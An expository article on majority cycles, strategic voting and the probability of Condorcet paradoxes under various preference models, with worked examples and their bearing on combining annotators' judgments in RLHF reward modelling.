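# How often majority votes cycle or can be manipulated, and what this means for aggregating human feedback in AI

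## Majority cycles, strategic voting and learning from human feedback

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision or ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the 18th century, and it expanded in the 20th with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Two problems recur in the field. With three or more alternatives, majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which is called a majority cycle. A voter can also sometimes get a better result by misreporting her ranking, which is called strategic voting. Both problems are now relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers who train language models on many people's judgments have to combine those judgments.

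Here n is the number of voters and m is the number of alternatives. A profile is the list of all n voters' rankings.

### The three-voter cycle

The smallest example of a majority cycle has three voters and three alternatives:

- Voter 1 ranks a first, then b, then c.
- Voter 2 ranks b first, then c, then a.
- Voter 3 ranks c first, then a, then b.

Each of these rankings is consistent, but the majority preferences between pairs of alternatives form a cycle. Voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, so a beats b by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 rank b above c, and voters 2 and 3 rank c above a, so b beats c and c beats a by the same margin. Whichever alternative the group picks, there is another that two of the three voters prefer.

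A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of votes. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and a chair puts two alternatives to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. The alternative that enters last always wins. For example, if a meets b first, a wins and then loses to c. With four alternatives, the winner can even be one that all the voters rank below the same other alternative, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows. Three voters hold the rankings b d c a, a b d c and c a b d, so all three prefer b to d. If the chair puts a against b, then the winner against c, then the winner against d, d wins.

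A majority graph makes such patterns easier to see. It has one point for each alternative, and an arrow runs from x to y whenever more voters rank x above y than y above x. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) uses a definition in which a tied pair has no arrow. For the three voters above, the arrows form a cycle from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a. A weighted majority graph also records the margin on each arrow, which is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. Here every margin is 1.

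### A cycle and a missing Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. In the majority graph it has an arrow to every other point. The three-voter example has a cycle and no Condorcet winner, and it is tempting to treat these as the same event. They come apart as soon as there are four alternatives. Let each of the three voters put a new alternative d at the top and leave the rest of the ranking alone:

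- Voter 1: d, a, b, c.
- Voter 2: d, b, c, a.
- Voter 3: d, c, a, b.

Now d beats each of the others by three votes to none, so it is the Condorcet winner, while a, b and c still form a cycle below it. Even if d beat each of them by only a bare majority, it would still be the Condorcet winner.

When n is odd and no voter ranks two alternatives equally, the absence of a Condorcet winner does imply a cycle, because no pair can tie. Every alternative then loses to some other one, so we can start at any alternative and keep moving to one that beats it. Since there are only m alternatives, this walk eventually returns to one it has already visited, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle. With an even number of voters, the argument can fail because pairs can tie. For example, if two voters rank the only two alternatives, a and b, in opposite orders, the graph has no arrows and therefore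 neither a winner nor a cycle.

So for odd n, a cycle is at least as likely as the absence of a Condorcet winner. The two probabilities are equal when m = 3, because a cycle among three alternatives involves all of them, but they can differ when m is 4 or more. Published figures for "Condorcet's paradox" may refer to either event, so readers need to check which. Which probability matters depends on the task. A committee that must hire one person needs a Condorcet winner and can ignore a cycle among the losing candidates, but cycles among any of the alternatives are a problem for anyone who wants a full ranking.

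### Six voting rules

Voting rules use different features of a profile, and they can disagree even when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with 21 voters. Three rank the alternatives a b c d, five a c b d, seven b d c a, and six c b d a. The table gives the result of each of six common rules on this profile.

| Rule | How it picks a winner | Result with the 21 voters |
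|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The alternative with the most first places wins. | a, with 8 first places |
| Borda | Each ballot gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it, and the highest total wins. | b, with 44 points to 38 for c |
| Veto | The alternative with the fewest last places wins. | b and c tie, with none |
| Copeland | The alternative with the best record of head-to-head wins minus losses wins. | c, with three wins |
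| Maximin | The alternative whose worst head-to-head margin is the best wins. | c, whose worst result is an 11–10 win over b |
| Kemeny | The rule finds the ranking that reverses the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences, and the top of that ranking wins. | c, at the top of the ranking c b d a |

Plurality elects candidate a, although 13 of the 21 voters rank it last. The Condorcet winner is c. Copeland, maximin and Kemeny always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, but plurality, Borda and veto sometimes do not. This may not be a defect in Borda. Its choice here, b, loses to c by a single vote but beats d by 21 to 0, and a defender of Borda would say that margins of that size should count. The dispute goes back to Condorcet and Borda and is still unsettled.

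On the three-voter cycle, all six rules produce a three-way tie. Each alternative has one first place, one last place, three Borda points, one pairwise win and one pairwise loss. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike must produce this tie, because the three alternatives are symmetric in the votes. Something outside the votes, such as a fixed order of the alternatives or a lottery, has to break it.

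### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings avoids this kind of trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the modern form of his result, which uses five conditions. The method must accept every possible profile (unrestricted domain). Its output must always be a ranking, which may have ties but no cycles (social ordering). If every voter strictly prefers x to y, the output must rank x above y (weak Pareto). There must be no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the output always follows (non-dictatorship). The order of x and y in the output must depend only on how the voters order x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow's theorem states that with more than two alternatives, no method meets all five conditions.

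Each familiar method fails a particular condition. Pairwise majority voting meets the last three conditions, but some profiles produce cycles. As Xia notes, majority voting would escape Arrow's theorem if cycles never occurred. Borda never produces a cycle, but it fails independence. Suppose three voters rank a b c x, two rank b c a x and two rank c a b x. The Borda totals are 15 for a, 14 for b and 13 for c. Now suppose the second group moves x up one place, to b c x a, and the third group moves it up two, to c x a b. No voter has changed how she ranks a, b and c relative to each other, yet their totals become 11, 12 and 13. Their order has reversed, even though x still finishes last.

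A voter manipulates an election when she misreports her ranking and so gets a winner she prefers to the one her honest ballot would have produced. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can manipulate it at any profile. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* follows the usual practice of treating manipulation as a technical term that implies no moral judgment. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in Shah's lecture slides on voting, applies to deterministic rules that choose one winner from three or more alternatives. If such a rule is strategyproof and lets every alternative win at some profile, it must have a dictator, meaning a voter whose favourite always wins. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the result from a more general theorem about games, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

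The exceptions are mostly unattractive. A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot counts. A rule that always elects the same alternative is also strategyproof, as is a majority vote between two alternatives fixed in advance. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives nobody a reason to misreport, but it can let a voter with very unusual tastes decide the outcome.

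Under Borda, a single voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her ranking. In one example, five voters hold the rankings c d b a, b a c d, a c b d, a c d b and d c a b. The totals are 10 for c, 9 for a, 6 for d and 5 for b, so c wins. The third voter prefers a to c. If she instead submits a b d c, moving c from second place to last, c drops to 8 points, a keeps its 9, and a wins.

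### Why both theorems are worst-case claims

Arrow's conditions and strategyproofness must hold at every profile, so a single bad profile shows that a rule violates them. Three voters with strict rankings of three alternatives can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and one of these is enough to prove that majority voting can cycle. The proof doesn't show how many of the others are bad or how often a real group would have one. Likewise, a rule is not strategyproof if one voter can gain by lying at one profile. The theorem establishes that the third voter in the Borda example has such an opportunity, but to recognise it she has to know, or guess well, how the other four will vote.

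Xia argues that worst-case guarantees suit rare, high-stakes elections but may be the wrong standard for the frequent, low-stakes group decisions that AI systems increasingly support. For those decisions, the useful quantity is how often failures occur. Xia's own method, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the voters' underlying preferences and then adds random noise. The case for looking at frequencies is strong, but rare failures can still matter when a system is used often. A system that combines people's votes a million times will meet a one-in-a-thousand profile about a thousand times. Whether that is tolerable depends on the actual probability and on how much harm each failure does.

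### Reinforcement learning from human feedback as an election

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a prominent method for fitting a language model to human preferences. Developers collect several responses to the same prompt and ask human annotators which of two responses is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a number. Then they train the language model further so that its responses score well on r.

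The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that an annotator prefers response a to response b depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Developers choose the r that makes the observed comparisons most probable. In practice, they minimise a sum in which each judgment that a is better than b adds a penalty of ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), which grows with r(b) − r(a).

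Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that learning from human feedback is largely a problem of social choice. The annotators are the voters, the responses are the alternatives, and the order of the scores is the group's ranking. They argue that maximum likelihood fits cases where annotators are noisy observers of one shared truth. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a proof is correct, but less so when annotators disagree about how blunt an answer should be or how to treat a contested moral question, because those disagreements come from different values and more data will not remove them.

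Scores also cannot form a cycle, because if r(a) is above r(b) and r(b) is above r(c), then r(a) is above r(c). When the annotators' majorities form a cycle, the fitted scores must contradict at least one of those majorities or include a tie. The highest-scoring response then depends on the fitting method, which tends to follow the Borda count when the scores can take any values.

Collecting human feedback differs from holding an election in ways that matter for measurement. An election typically has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, most of which no annotator will ever see. The reward model has to extrapolate to these from the features of the few responses that people compared. Ge and colleagues assume that annotators submit full rankings to simplify the mathematics, and do not regard this as a fundamental limitation, but real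 datasets consist of pairwise comparisons, and each annotator sees only a few of the possible pairs.

Such gaps can create the appearance of a cycle where there is none. For example, three annotators might have the full rankings c a b, a b c and c a b. Their majority preferences contain no cycle, since c beats a, a beats b, and c beats b. But if the first annotator judges only a against b, the second only b against c, and the third only c against a, and all answer honestly, then in the pooled data a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. With more judgments on each pair, a false cycle becomes less likely, and a cycle that persists is better evidence of a real conflict among the annotators.

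Anyone who combines votes or annotations therefore needs estimates that the two theorems do not supply. Given n, m and some account of how people's rankings arise, they need to know how likely the majorities are to form a cycle. They also need to know how likely the profile is to be manipulable, meaning that some voter or coalition could get a result it prefers by misreporting.

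## Choosing a probability model for preferences

Any estimate of how often majorities cycle requires an assumption about how voters come to hold their rankings. For a large group ranking three alternatives, the probability of a cycle can be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on the assumption. The models below start with the simplest and end with the one that assumes least about what people want.

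### Impartial culture

Under impartial culture, each voter draws a ranking independently, and all m! rankings of the m alternatives are equally likely. With three voters and three alternatives, the 216 profiles are equally likely, so we only have to count the cyclic ones. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each of these majorities needs at least two voters, so the voters must hold at least six of these pairwise preferences between them. Each voter can hold at most two, because no ranking puts a above b, b above c and c above a. So every voter holds exactly two, and each leaves out a different one. The three rankings must be a b c, b c a and c a b, which can be assigned to the voters in six ways. The opposite cycle also arises in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

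The chance of a cycle rises slightly with the number of voters. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) tabulates earlier calculations of 6.9% for five voters and 8.2% for fifteen. The limit is about 8.8%, which Georges-Théodule Guilbaud first computed in 1952.

The limit comes from the central limit theorem. Each voter adds 1 to the margin of a over b if she ranks a higher and subtracts 1 if she ranks b higher. In a large group, the margins divided by √n are close to normally distributed, but they are correlated. Let ρ_a be the correlation between a's margin over b and a's margin over c. A voter who puts a first or last moves both margins the same way, and four of the six rankings do this. The other two put a in the middle and move the margins in opposite ways. So ρ_a = 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3, and ρ_b and ρ_c have the same value. When every pair is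 tied in the population, the formula for three correlated normal variables gives

P(cycle) = 1/4 − (1/(2π)) × (arcsin ρ_a + arcsin ρ_b + arcsin ρ_c)

When all three correlations are 1/3, the probability of a cycle is 1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088. The probability would be 1/4 if the three majorities were independent coin tosses, since two of their eight possible patterns are cycles. We subtract the arcsin term because each voter's own ranking is consistent.

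More alternatives make a much bigger difference than more voters. The table converts Harrison-Trainor's figures into the chance that there is no Condorcet winner.

| Voters | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 | m = 7 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 31.8% | 35.9% |
| Limit for large n | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 41.5% |

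With ten alternatives, the limit is 48.9%. With four or more alternatives, the chance of a cycle somewhere in the majority graph is higher than these figures, because there can also be a cycle among the alternatives that a Condorcet winner beats.

Impartial culture is a convenient baseline because it has no parameters to estimate and often allows exact calculation, but it describes people poorly. It implies that no alternative is better liked than any other, and that a voter's opinion of one alternative is unrelated to her opinion of similar ones. In an example from *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022), friends are choosing a holiday rental, and somebody who likes beaches will probably rank all the beach houses fairly high. *Towards Reality* (Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rothe, 2020) states that real voting data are easy to tell apart from data that impartial culture generates.

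### Impartial anonymous culture

Impartial anonymous culture makes every possible tally equally likely. A tally is the number of voters who hold each ranking, regardless of who they are. Three voters and three alternatives allow 56 tallies. Two of them are cyclic, one for each direction of the cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 3.6%, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. With three alternatives, the chance tends to 1/16, or 6.25%, as the number of voters grows, according to *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003).

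The chance is lower under impartial anonymous culture because voters agree more often. With three voters, a tally of three given, different rankings is as likely under this model as a unanimous tally for one given ranking. Under impartial culture, the first tally is six times as likely as the second, because three different rankings can be assigned to three voters in six ways.

The same model has a second description that is easier to interpret. The share of the population that holds each ranking is drawn at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and each voter then draws a ranking according to those shares. A large group will have the same majorities as its population, so 1/16 is the chance that a population drawn in this way has cyclic majorities. This is more realistic than impartial culture in one respect, because some rankings can be more popular than others. But there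 is no reason to think that all combinations of shares are equally likely, and the model still cannot represent one alternative being better than the rest.

### The Mallows and Plackett–Luce models

The Mallows model starts from a central ranking R and a number φ between 0 and 1. A voter holds the ranking W with probability φ^d / Z, where d is the number of pairs that W and R order differently. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and equals (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)). At φ = 0 every voter holds the central ranking, and at φ = 1 the model is impartial culture.

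With three alternatives and φ = 0.5, Z is 2.625. A voter holds the central ranking with probability 38% and its exact reverse with probability 5%. Three such voters produce a majority cycle with probability 6(φ⁴ + φ⁵)/Z³, or 3.1%. For any φ below 1, this probability approaches zero as the group grows, because each voter is more likely than not to order any given pair as the central ranking does.

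The Plackett–Luce model gives each alternative a positive weight. A voter picks her first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second from the remaining alternatives in the same way, and so on. If a, b and c have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ranking a b c has probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30, and the ranking c b a has probability 0.2 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.075.

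Under Plackett–Luce, the chance that a voter ranks a above b is a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each weight equal to exp(r). The majorities of a large group will therefore follow the order of the weights, so a developer who takes literally the Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models is assuming that cycles are sampling noise.

Both models suit people who are trying, with some error, to report the same thing. They fit poorly when a group contains several camps. Suppose a third of the voters follow a Mallows model centred on a b c, a third follow one centred on b c a, and a third follow one centred on c a b, all with φ = 0.5. Across the whole group, the expected share preferring a to b is 52.4%, as is the share preferring b to c and the share preferring c to a. If the group is large enough, its majority preferences will almost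 certainly cycle, although no camp would cycle on its own.

Baumeister and colleagues object on more practical grounds that richer models such as Mallows give realistic results only when fitted to real data, and suitable data may be hard to find. Even with suitable data, the conclusions hold only for the fitted distribution.

### When impartial culture gives the most cycles

People often defend impartial culture as a worst case, arguing that real groups should cycle less often than it predicts. Tsetlin and colleagues proved a version of this claim for three alternatives, in the limit of infinitely many voters whose preferences are drawn independently from one population. Voters may be indifferent between alternatives. The population's own majorities must be transitive, meaning that if at least half of those with a preference favour x over y, and at least half favour y over z, then at least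 half must favour x over z. Among all such populations, impartial culture gives the highest chance of a cycle.

The proof starts by supposing that some pair isn't tied in the population, say because a majority prefers a to b. By transitivity, there is also a strict majority for a over c or for c over b. Either of the two possible cycles can then appear only if the sample reverses at least one strict majority, and the chance of that goes to zero as the sample grows. So only populations in which all three pairs are tied can keep producing cycles.

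The second step compares these tied populations using the arcsine formula. When nobody is indifferent, ρ_a, ρ_b and ρ_c always add up to 1, because in every ranking the top and bottom alternatives each contribute +1 and the middle one contributes −1. The chance of a cycle is then highest when the three correlations are equal, because that minimizes the sum of their arcsines. In a population split evenly between a b c and c b a, every pair is also tied, but ρ_a and ρ_c are 1 and ρ_b is −1, so the formula gives a zero chance of a cycle. Indifference also lowers the chance of a cycle. Tsetlin and colleagues cite a simulation by Jones and co-authors with 1,000,001 voters, in which allowing voters to rank alternatives equally cut the chance from 8.8% to 5.6%.

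No condition of the theorem has been shown to be unnecessary. A finite sample from a population with transitive majorities can produce a cycle far more often than a sample from impartial culture. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half of voters rank the alternatives a b c and the rest divide equally between c a b and b c a. About three quarters prefer a to b and about three quarters prefer b to c, but only slightly more than half prefer a to c. In a sample of 101 voters, the first two majorities are nearly certain and c beats a almost half the time, so the chance of a cycle is close to 50%. For more than three alternatives, the theorem is only a conjecture.

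Transitivity is the most important condition. Sauermann considers voters who draw only from the rotations of a single ranking. For three alternatives, these are a b c, b c a and c a b, each with probability 1/3. She proves that no other distribution gives a lower chance of a Condorcet winner, for any number of alternatives and any odd number of voters. With three alternatives, her formula gives a 22% chance of no Condorcet winner for three voters and 74% for fifteen. Under impartial culture, the chances are 5.6% and 8.2%. Her result refutes William Gehrlein's earlier claim that impartial culture is the worst case in general.

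The 8.8% figure is also sensitive to small departures from impartial culture. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) shows that, for three alternatives, the chance of a cycle can converge to 0 or to 1 as the group grows, even in populations arbitrarily close to impartial culture. Moving a little probability from one ranking to another is often enough to make it converge to 0. List thinks convergence to 0 is more common in practice, partly because its mathematical condition is easier to meet and partly because observed cycles are rare. If every pair in the population has a margin of at least 10 percentage points and the majorities are transitive, Tsetlin and colleagues calculate that 951 voters are enough to keep the chance of a cycle among m alternatives below 0.001 × m(m − 1)/2, which is 0.3% for three alternatives.

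So 8.8% is best read as an upper bound, not a forecast, for large groups choosing among three alternatives, and only when there is reason to believe that the population's majority preferences don't cycle.

### The smoothed model

Smoothed analysis tries to avoid committing to one distribution. It comes from the study of algorithms. The simplex algorithm solves linear programs, which are problems of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It is fast in practice, but on some contrived inputs its running time grows exponentially. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the gap by combining an adversary with noise. If T(x) is the running time on input x, the three ways of measuring it are:

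- Worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all inputs x.
- Average case: the expected value of T(x) when x comes from a given distribution.
- Smoothed: the maximum over x of the expected value of T(x + ε), where ε is random noise.

The smoothed time is short when hard inputs are so isolated that a little noise almost always moves the input off them. Real inputs contain measurement error, so adding noise is a reasonable way to model practice. Spielman and Teng received the 2008 Gödel Prize for the work, as Baumeister and colleagues recount.

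Xia carried the idea over to voting in 2020. The model needs a set Π of probability distributions over the m! rankings, which represents everything the adversary is allowed to choose. The adversary picks a distribution π_i from Π for each voter i, and different voters can get different distributions. Each voter then draws a ranking from her own π_i, independently of the others. The smoothed likelihood of a cycle is

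max over (π_1, …, π_n) in Πⁿ of Pr(the profile has a majority cycle)

Xia states the definition equivalently, as the lowest chance of avoiding a cycle. The theorems also require Π to be closed, a technical condition, and strictly positive, which means that for some fixed ε > 0, every distribution in Π gives every ranking a probability of at least ε.

The smoothed model is the same as impartial culture if Π contains only the uniform distribution. If Π contains every Mallows distribution with φ between 0.5 and 1, the adversary can give each voter her own central ranking, and so can build the three camps described above and make a cycle nearly certain in a large group. Xia's theorem on cycles shows which sets Π allow this and which make the probability of a cycle approach zero as n grows.

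Much therefore depends on the choice of Π. Anyone applying the model to annotators still has to say which distributions are plausible for them, and if Π is very permissive, the result will always be that cycles can happen. A referee of Xia's paper made the related point that a small perturbation turns a bad input into a good one in linear programming, but a population with strongly cyclic majorities is just as cyclic after the noise as before. This objection is fair if we expect smoothing to remove cycles, but the model is still useful for distinguishing populations in which cycles persist from those in which they are accidental.

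### An adversary who fixes the profile

Another referee of Xia's paper objected to the name, because Spielman and Teng's adversary picks an input and Xia's picks distributions. Later papers mostly call Xia's model "semi-random". In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) use a version closer to Spielman and Teng's. Their adversary fixes a complete starting profile, and noise then replaces each voter's ranking with a random one drawn from a distribution centred on it. Apart from its centre, the distribution is the same for every voter. In Xia's terms, Π contains one distribution for each of the m! possible starting rankings. Flanigan and colleagues regard this restriction as mild and adopt it mainly to simplify the exposition.

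They also give an intuition for when noise helps. It helps when the bad profiles lie on or near a thin boundary, because almost any noise moves the profile away. It doesn't help when they fill a large connected region, because the adversary can start with a profile deep inside, and a small perturbation will not move it out. Cyclic profiles with wide margins fill such regions. Profiles at which a few voters can change the winner lie near boundaries, so the version with altered votes matters more for manipulation than for cycles.

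A more serious disagreement concerns strict positivity, the assumption that noise has some minimum chance of turning any ranking into any other, including its exact reverse. Flanigan and colleagues find this unrealistic, since a passing mood or a badly worded question rarely reverses all of somebody's opinions. They also point out that earlier bounds on how fast axiom violations disappear as the electorate grows contain a hidden factor of 1/p^(3/2), where p is this minimum probability. For Mallows noise with ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, p is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the factor is about 10²⁴. A bound with a factor that large is informative only for electorates far larger than any real one. Anyone who uses a smoothed bound for a few thousand annotators should therefore check how it depends on p.

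Baumeister and colleagues proposed smoothed analysis for voting in the same year as Xia, and independently. They apply Mallows noise to each ballot of a fixed profile, so that φ = 0 gives the worst case and φ = 1 gives impartial culture. For approval ballots, on which a voter marks each alternative as acceptable or not, they measure noise by the number of changed marks. They were mainly interested in how hard it is to compute winners and manipulations, and their paper is a proposal without theorems. *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020) applies this approach to two rules whose results are hard to compute in the worst case.

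### Independent noise and shared influences

Xia's model and the version by Flanigan and colleagues both assume that the noise is independent across voters, an assumption Flanigan and colleagues call critical to the analysis of both. It applies only to voters' random departures from their underlying preferences, and the adversary can correlate those preferences in any way. Xia defends the assumption as standard in smoothed analysis and in statistical models of choice such as logistic regression. A referee of Xia's paper replied that it may be unrealistic for voters on a social network, who influence one another.

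Annotators raise the same difficulty, since they usually share instructions and training. Their judgments can still be independent under a shared instruction. If annotators are all told to prefer shorter answers, each annotator's distribution shifts towards shorter answers, and the smoothed model can represent the shifted distributions. Independence fails when the shared influence is itself unpredictable, as when a guideline is ambiguous and a trainer settles its meaning for the whole team in one session. Her interpretation moves the annotators' judgments together, and hiring more people from the same session will not average the effect out.

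Even weak correlation between annotators' errors can matter in a large team. If any two annotators' errors have correlation ρ, averaging the judgments of n annotators is only as accurate as averaging those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,000 annotators and ρ = 0.05, that is about 20, so a bound that shrinks exponentially in n would be far too optimistic for n = 1,000.

Correlation between annotators' judgments can make cycles rarer or more common. When annotators lean towards the same ranking, they agree more and cycles become rarer. Cycles are a greater risk when different teams judge different pairs. If one team has learned to reward brevity and compares a with b, a second has learned to reward accuracy and compares b with c, and a third has learned to reward a friendly tone and compares c with a, the pooled majorities can form a cycle that persists however many judgments each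 team adds. Developers can look for this by recording each annotator's training session and guideline version, assigning pairs to teams at random, and checking whether the majorities differ between teams.

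## Chance of a cycle with few alternatives and many voters

Larger groups usually have more stable majorities, but in the smoothed model, whether cycles disappear as a group grows depends on which distributions the adversary may assign to voters. For a fixed number of alternatives m, Xia's theorem determines exactly which sets of distributions make the chance of a cycle fall exponentially as the number of voters n grows, whatever the adversary does. With any other set, the adversary can keep that chance from falling to zero.

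### The dividing line

The theorem is about mixtures, which are weighted averages of the distributions in the adversary's set Π. If a third of the voters get π₁ and the rest get π₂, the expected share of each ranking in the whole group is one third of its probability under π₁ plus two thirds of its probability under π₂. By choosing how many voters get each distribution, the adversary can bring the expected shares in a large enough group arbitrarily close to any mixture.

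The theorem also uses weak majority cycles. A weak majority cycle exists if we can break any ties in a way that produces a cycle. For example, if a ties with b, b beats c and c ties with a, there is a weak cycle, because we can break the ties in favor of a over b and c over a. A tie doesn't always create a weak cycle, though. If a ties with b and both beat c, neither way of breaking the tie produces a cycle.

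Suppose Π is closed and strictly positive. Xia's theorem then has two cases:

- If no mixture of distributions in Π has a weak majority cycle, the smoothed likelihood of a cycle is at most e^(−kn) for some constant k > 0 and all large n.
- If some mixture has a weak majority cycle, there is a constant δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, the adversary can make the chance of a cycle at least δ.

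The constants k and δ depend on m and Π but not on n. The chance never shrinks at an intermediate rate, such as 1/√n.

In the second case, the adversary can push the chance of a cycle towards 1 if a mixture has a cycle without any ties. If every cycle in the mixture includes a tie, the outcome depends on which way the tied pairs go in the actual vote. When one pair is tied and the other two have clear majorities, the cycle appears about half the time. When all voters draw their rankings of three alternatives uniformly at random, every pair is tied in the mixture and the chance of a cycle is 8.8%.

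### How the proof works

With three alternatives, let x_abc be the number of voters who hold the ranking a b c, and so on for the other five rankings. The cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a occurs exactly when three inequalities hold:

- a beats b: x_bac + x_bca + x_cba < x_abc + x_acb + x_cab
- b beats c: x_acb + x_cab + x_cba < x_abc + x_bac + x_bca
- c beats a: x_abc + x_acb + x_bac < x_bca + x_cab + x_cba

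Doubling all six counts doesn't change whether these inequalities hold, so we can test them on a distribution's probabilities as well as on a profile's counts.

Xia's main lemma covers any event that we can write as a list of linear equations and strict inequalities of this kind. It compares the event with the set of mixtures, after relaxing each "less than" to "less than or equal to". The event's probability then has one of three upper bounds:

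- It is zero if no counts satisfy the conditions.
- It is exponentially small in n if some counts satisfy them but no mixture satisfies the relaxed version.
- It is at most a constant times n^(−r/2) if some mixture satisfies the relaxed version. Here r is the rank of the equations, meaning the number of them that are independent.

If no mixture satisfies the relaxed conditions, every mixture is at least a fixed positive distance from any solution of those conditions. The group's expected shares form a mixture, so the event can happen only if the actual share of some ranking differs from its expected value by at least a fixed amount. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, shows that the chance of this is exponentially small in the number of voters.

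The polynomial bound comes from requiring counts to be exactly equal. A count in a group of n voters typically varies by about √n, so the chance that the difference between two counts is exactly zero is about 1/√n. Each further independent equation multiplies the chance by about 1/√n again. For example, an exact tie between a and b is one equation, and under impartial culture its chance is about 8% with 100 voters and 0.8% with 10,000. Strict inequalities are much easier to satisfy. If the mixture lies on the boundary of an inequality, random variation can push the profile to the correct side with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows.

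The conditions for a cycle are three inequalities and no equations, so r is 0, n^(−r/2) is 1, and the theorem has no intermediate rate. Xia also proves that the adversary can attain the lemma's nonzero rates, up to constants, at some group size in every range from n′ to Cn′, where C is fixed. The phrase "infinitely many n" in the theorem comes from this part of the lemma. The lemma has to allow for gaps between these group sizes because it also covers events such as exact ties, which are impossible between two alternatives when n is odd.

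For more than three alternatives, Xia writes one system for each possible majority graph, with t independent equations for a graph with t tied pairs. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every majority graph arises from some profile, so the lemma's zero case never applies. For the exponential bound, Xia adds up the probabilities of all the graphs that contain a cycle. (The argument requires graphs with a cycle, although the appendix describes them as the graphs without weak cycles.) For the lower bound, Xia takes a mixture with a weak cycle and settles its ties so that the cycle is complete and no ties remain.

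The number of possible graphs doesn't depend on the number of voters, but it grows very quickly with the number of alternatives. Three alternatives have 27 possible graphs, and ten have about 3 × 10²¹. The theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee when there are many alternatives and few voters.

A referee of Xia's paper argued that the theorem was effectively already known. Ioannis Caragiannis, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah had shown that, under a Mallows model, a number of votes proportional to ln(m/ε) is enough to keep the chance of a cycle below ε. Xia concedes in the published paper that the result may be unsurprising and that the exponential part is easy to prove, but claims that the complete dividing line is new. The dividing line is the useful part for somebody choosing a model of annotators, because it shows which assumptions rule out cycles.

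### One, two and three camps of voters

Suppose first that every voter follows a Mallows model with the same centre a b c and φ = 0.5. Each voter ranks a above b with probability 2/3, b above c with probability 2/3, and a above c with probability 16/21, or 76%. The only mixture is this distribution, which has no weak cycle, so the chance of a cycle falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

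If n voters independently rank a above b with probability p > 1/2, the chance that a fails to win a majority over b is at most exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²), by Hoeffding's inequality. One of the two possible cycles requires b to beat a, which with 101 voters has a chance of at most exp(−202/36), or 0.37%. The other requires c to beat a, which has a chance of at most about one in a million. So the chance of any cycle is below about 0.4%. With 201 voters, the same bound is 0.0014%. The actual chances are lower than these bounds, because the first cycle also requires c to beat b.

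The adversary could also use a second centre, b c a, with the same φ. Both centres put b above c, so a cycle must have b beating c, c beating a and a beating b. For a to at least tie with b in expectation, more than 61% of voters must have the centre a b c. For c to at least tie with a in expectation, fewer than 39% must have it. No split of the voters meets both conditions, so the chance of a cycle still falls exponentially.

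With a third centre, c a b, and three equal camps, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Each majority in the cycle has the expected share of 52.4% given earlier, the average of 2/3, 5/21 and 2/3, so the mixture has a cycle without ties. The first figure in the table is exact, and the others use the normal approximation.

| Voters, in three equal camps | Chance of a majority cycle |
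|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6% |
| 303 | about 50% |
| 999 | about 85% |
| 3,003 | about 99% |

Without noise, the chance of a cycle would be 100% in every row. Noise hides the conflict between the camps when the group is small, but this effect fades as the group grows. Hiring more annotators from the same three camps would therefore make a cycle more likely.

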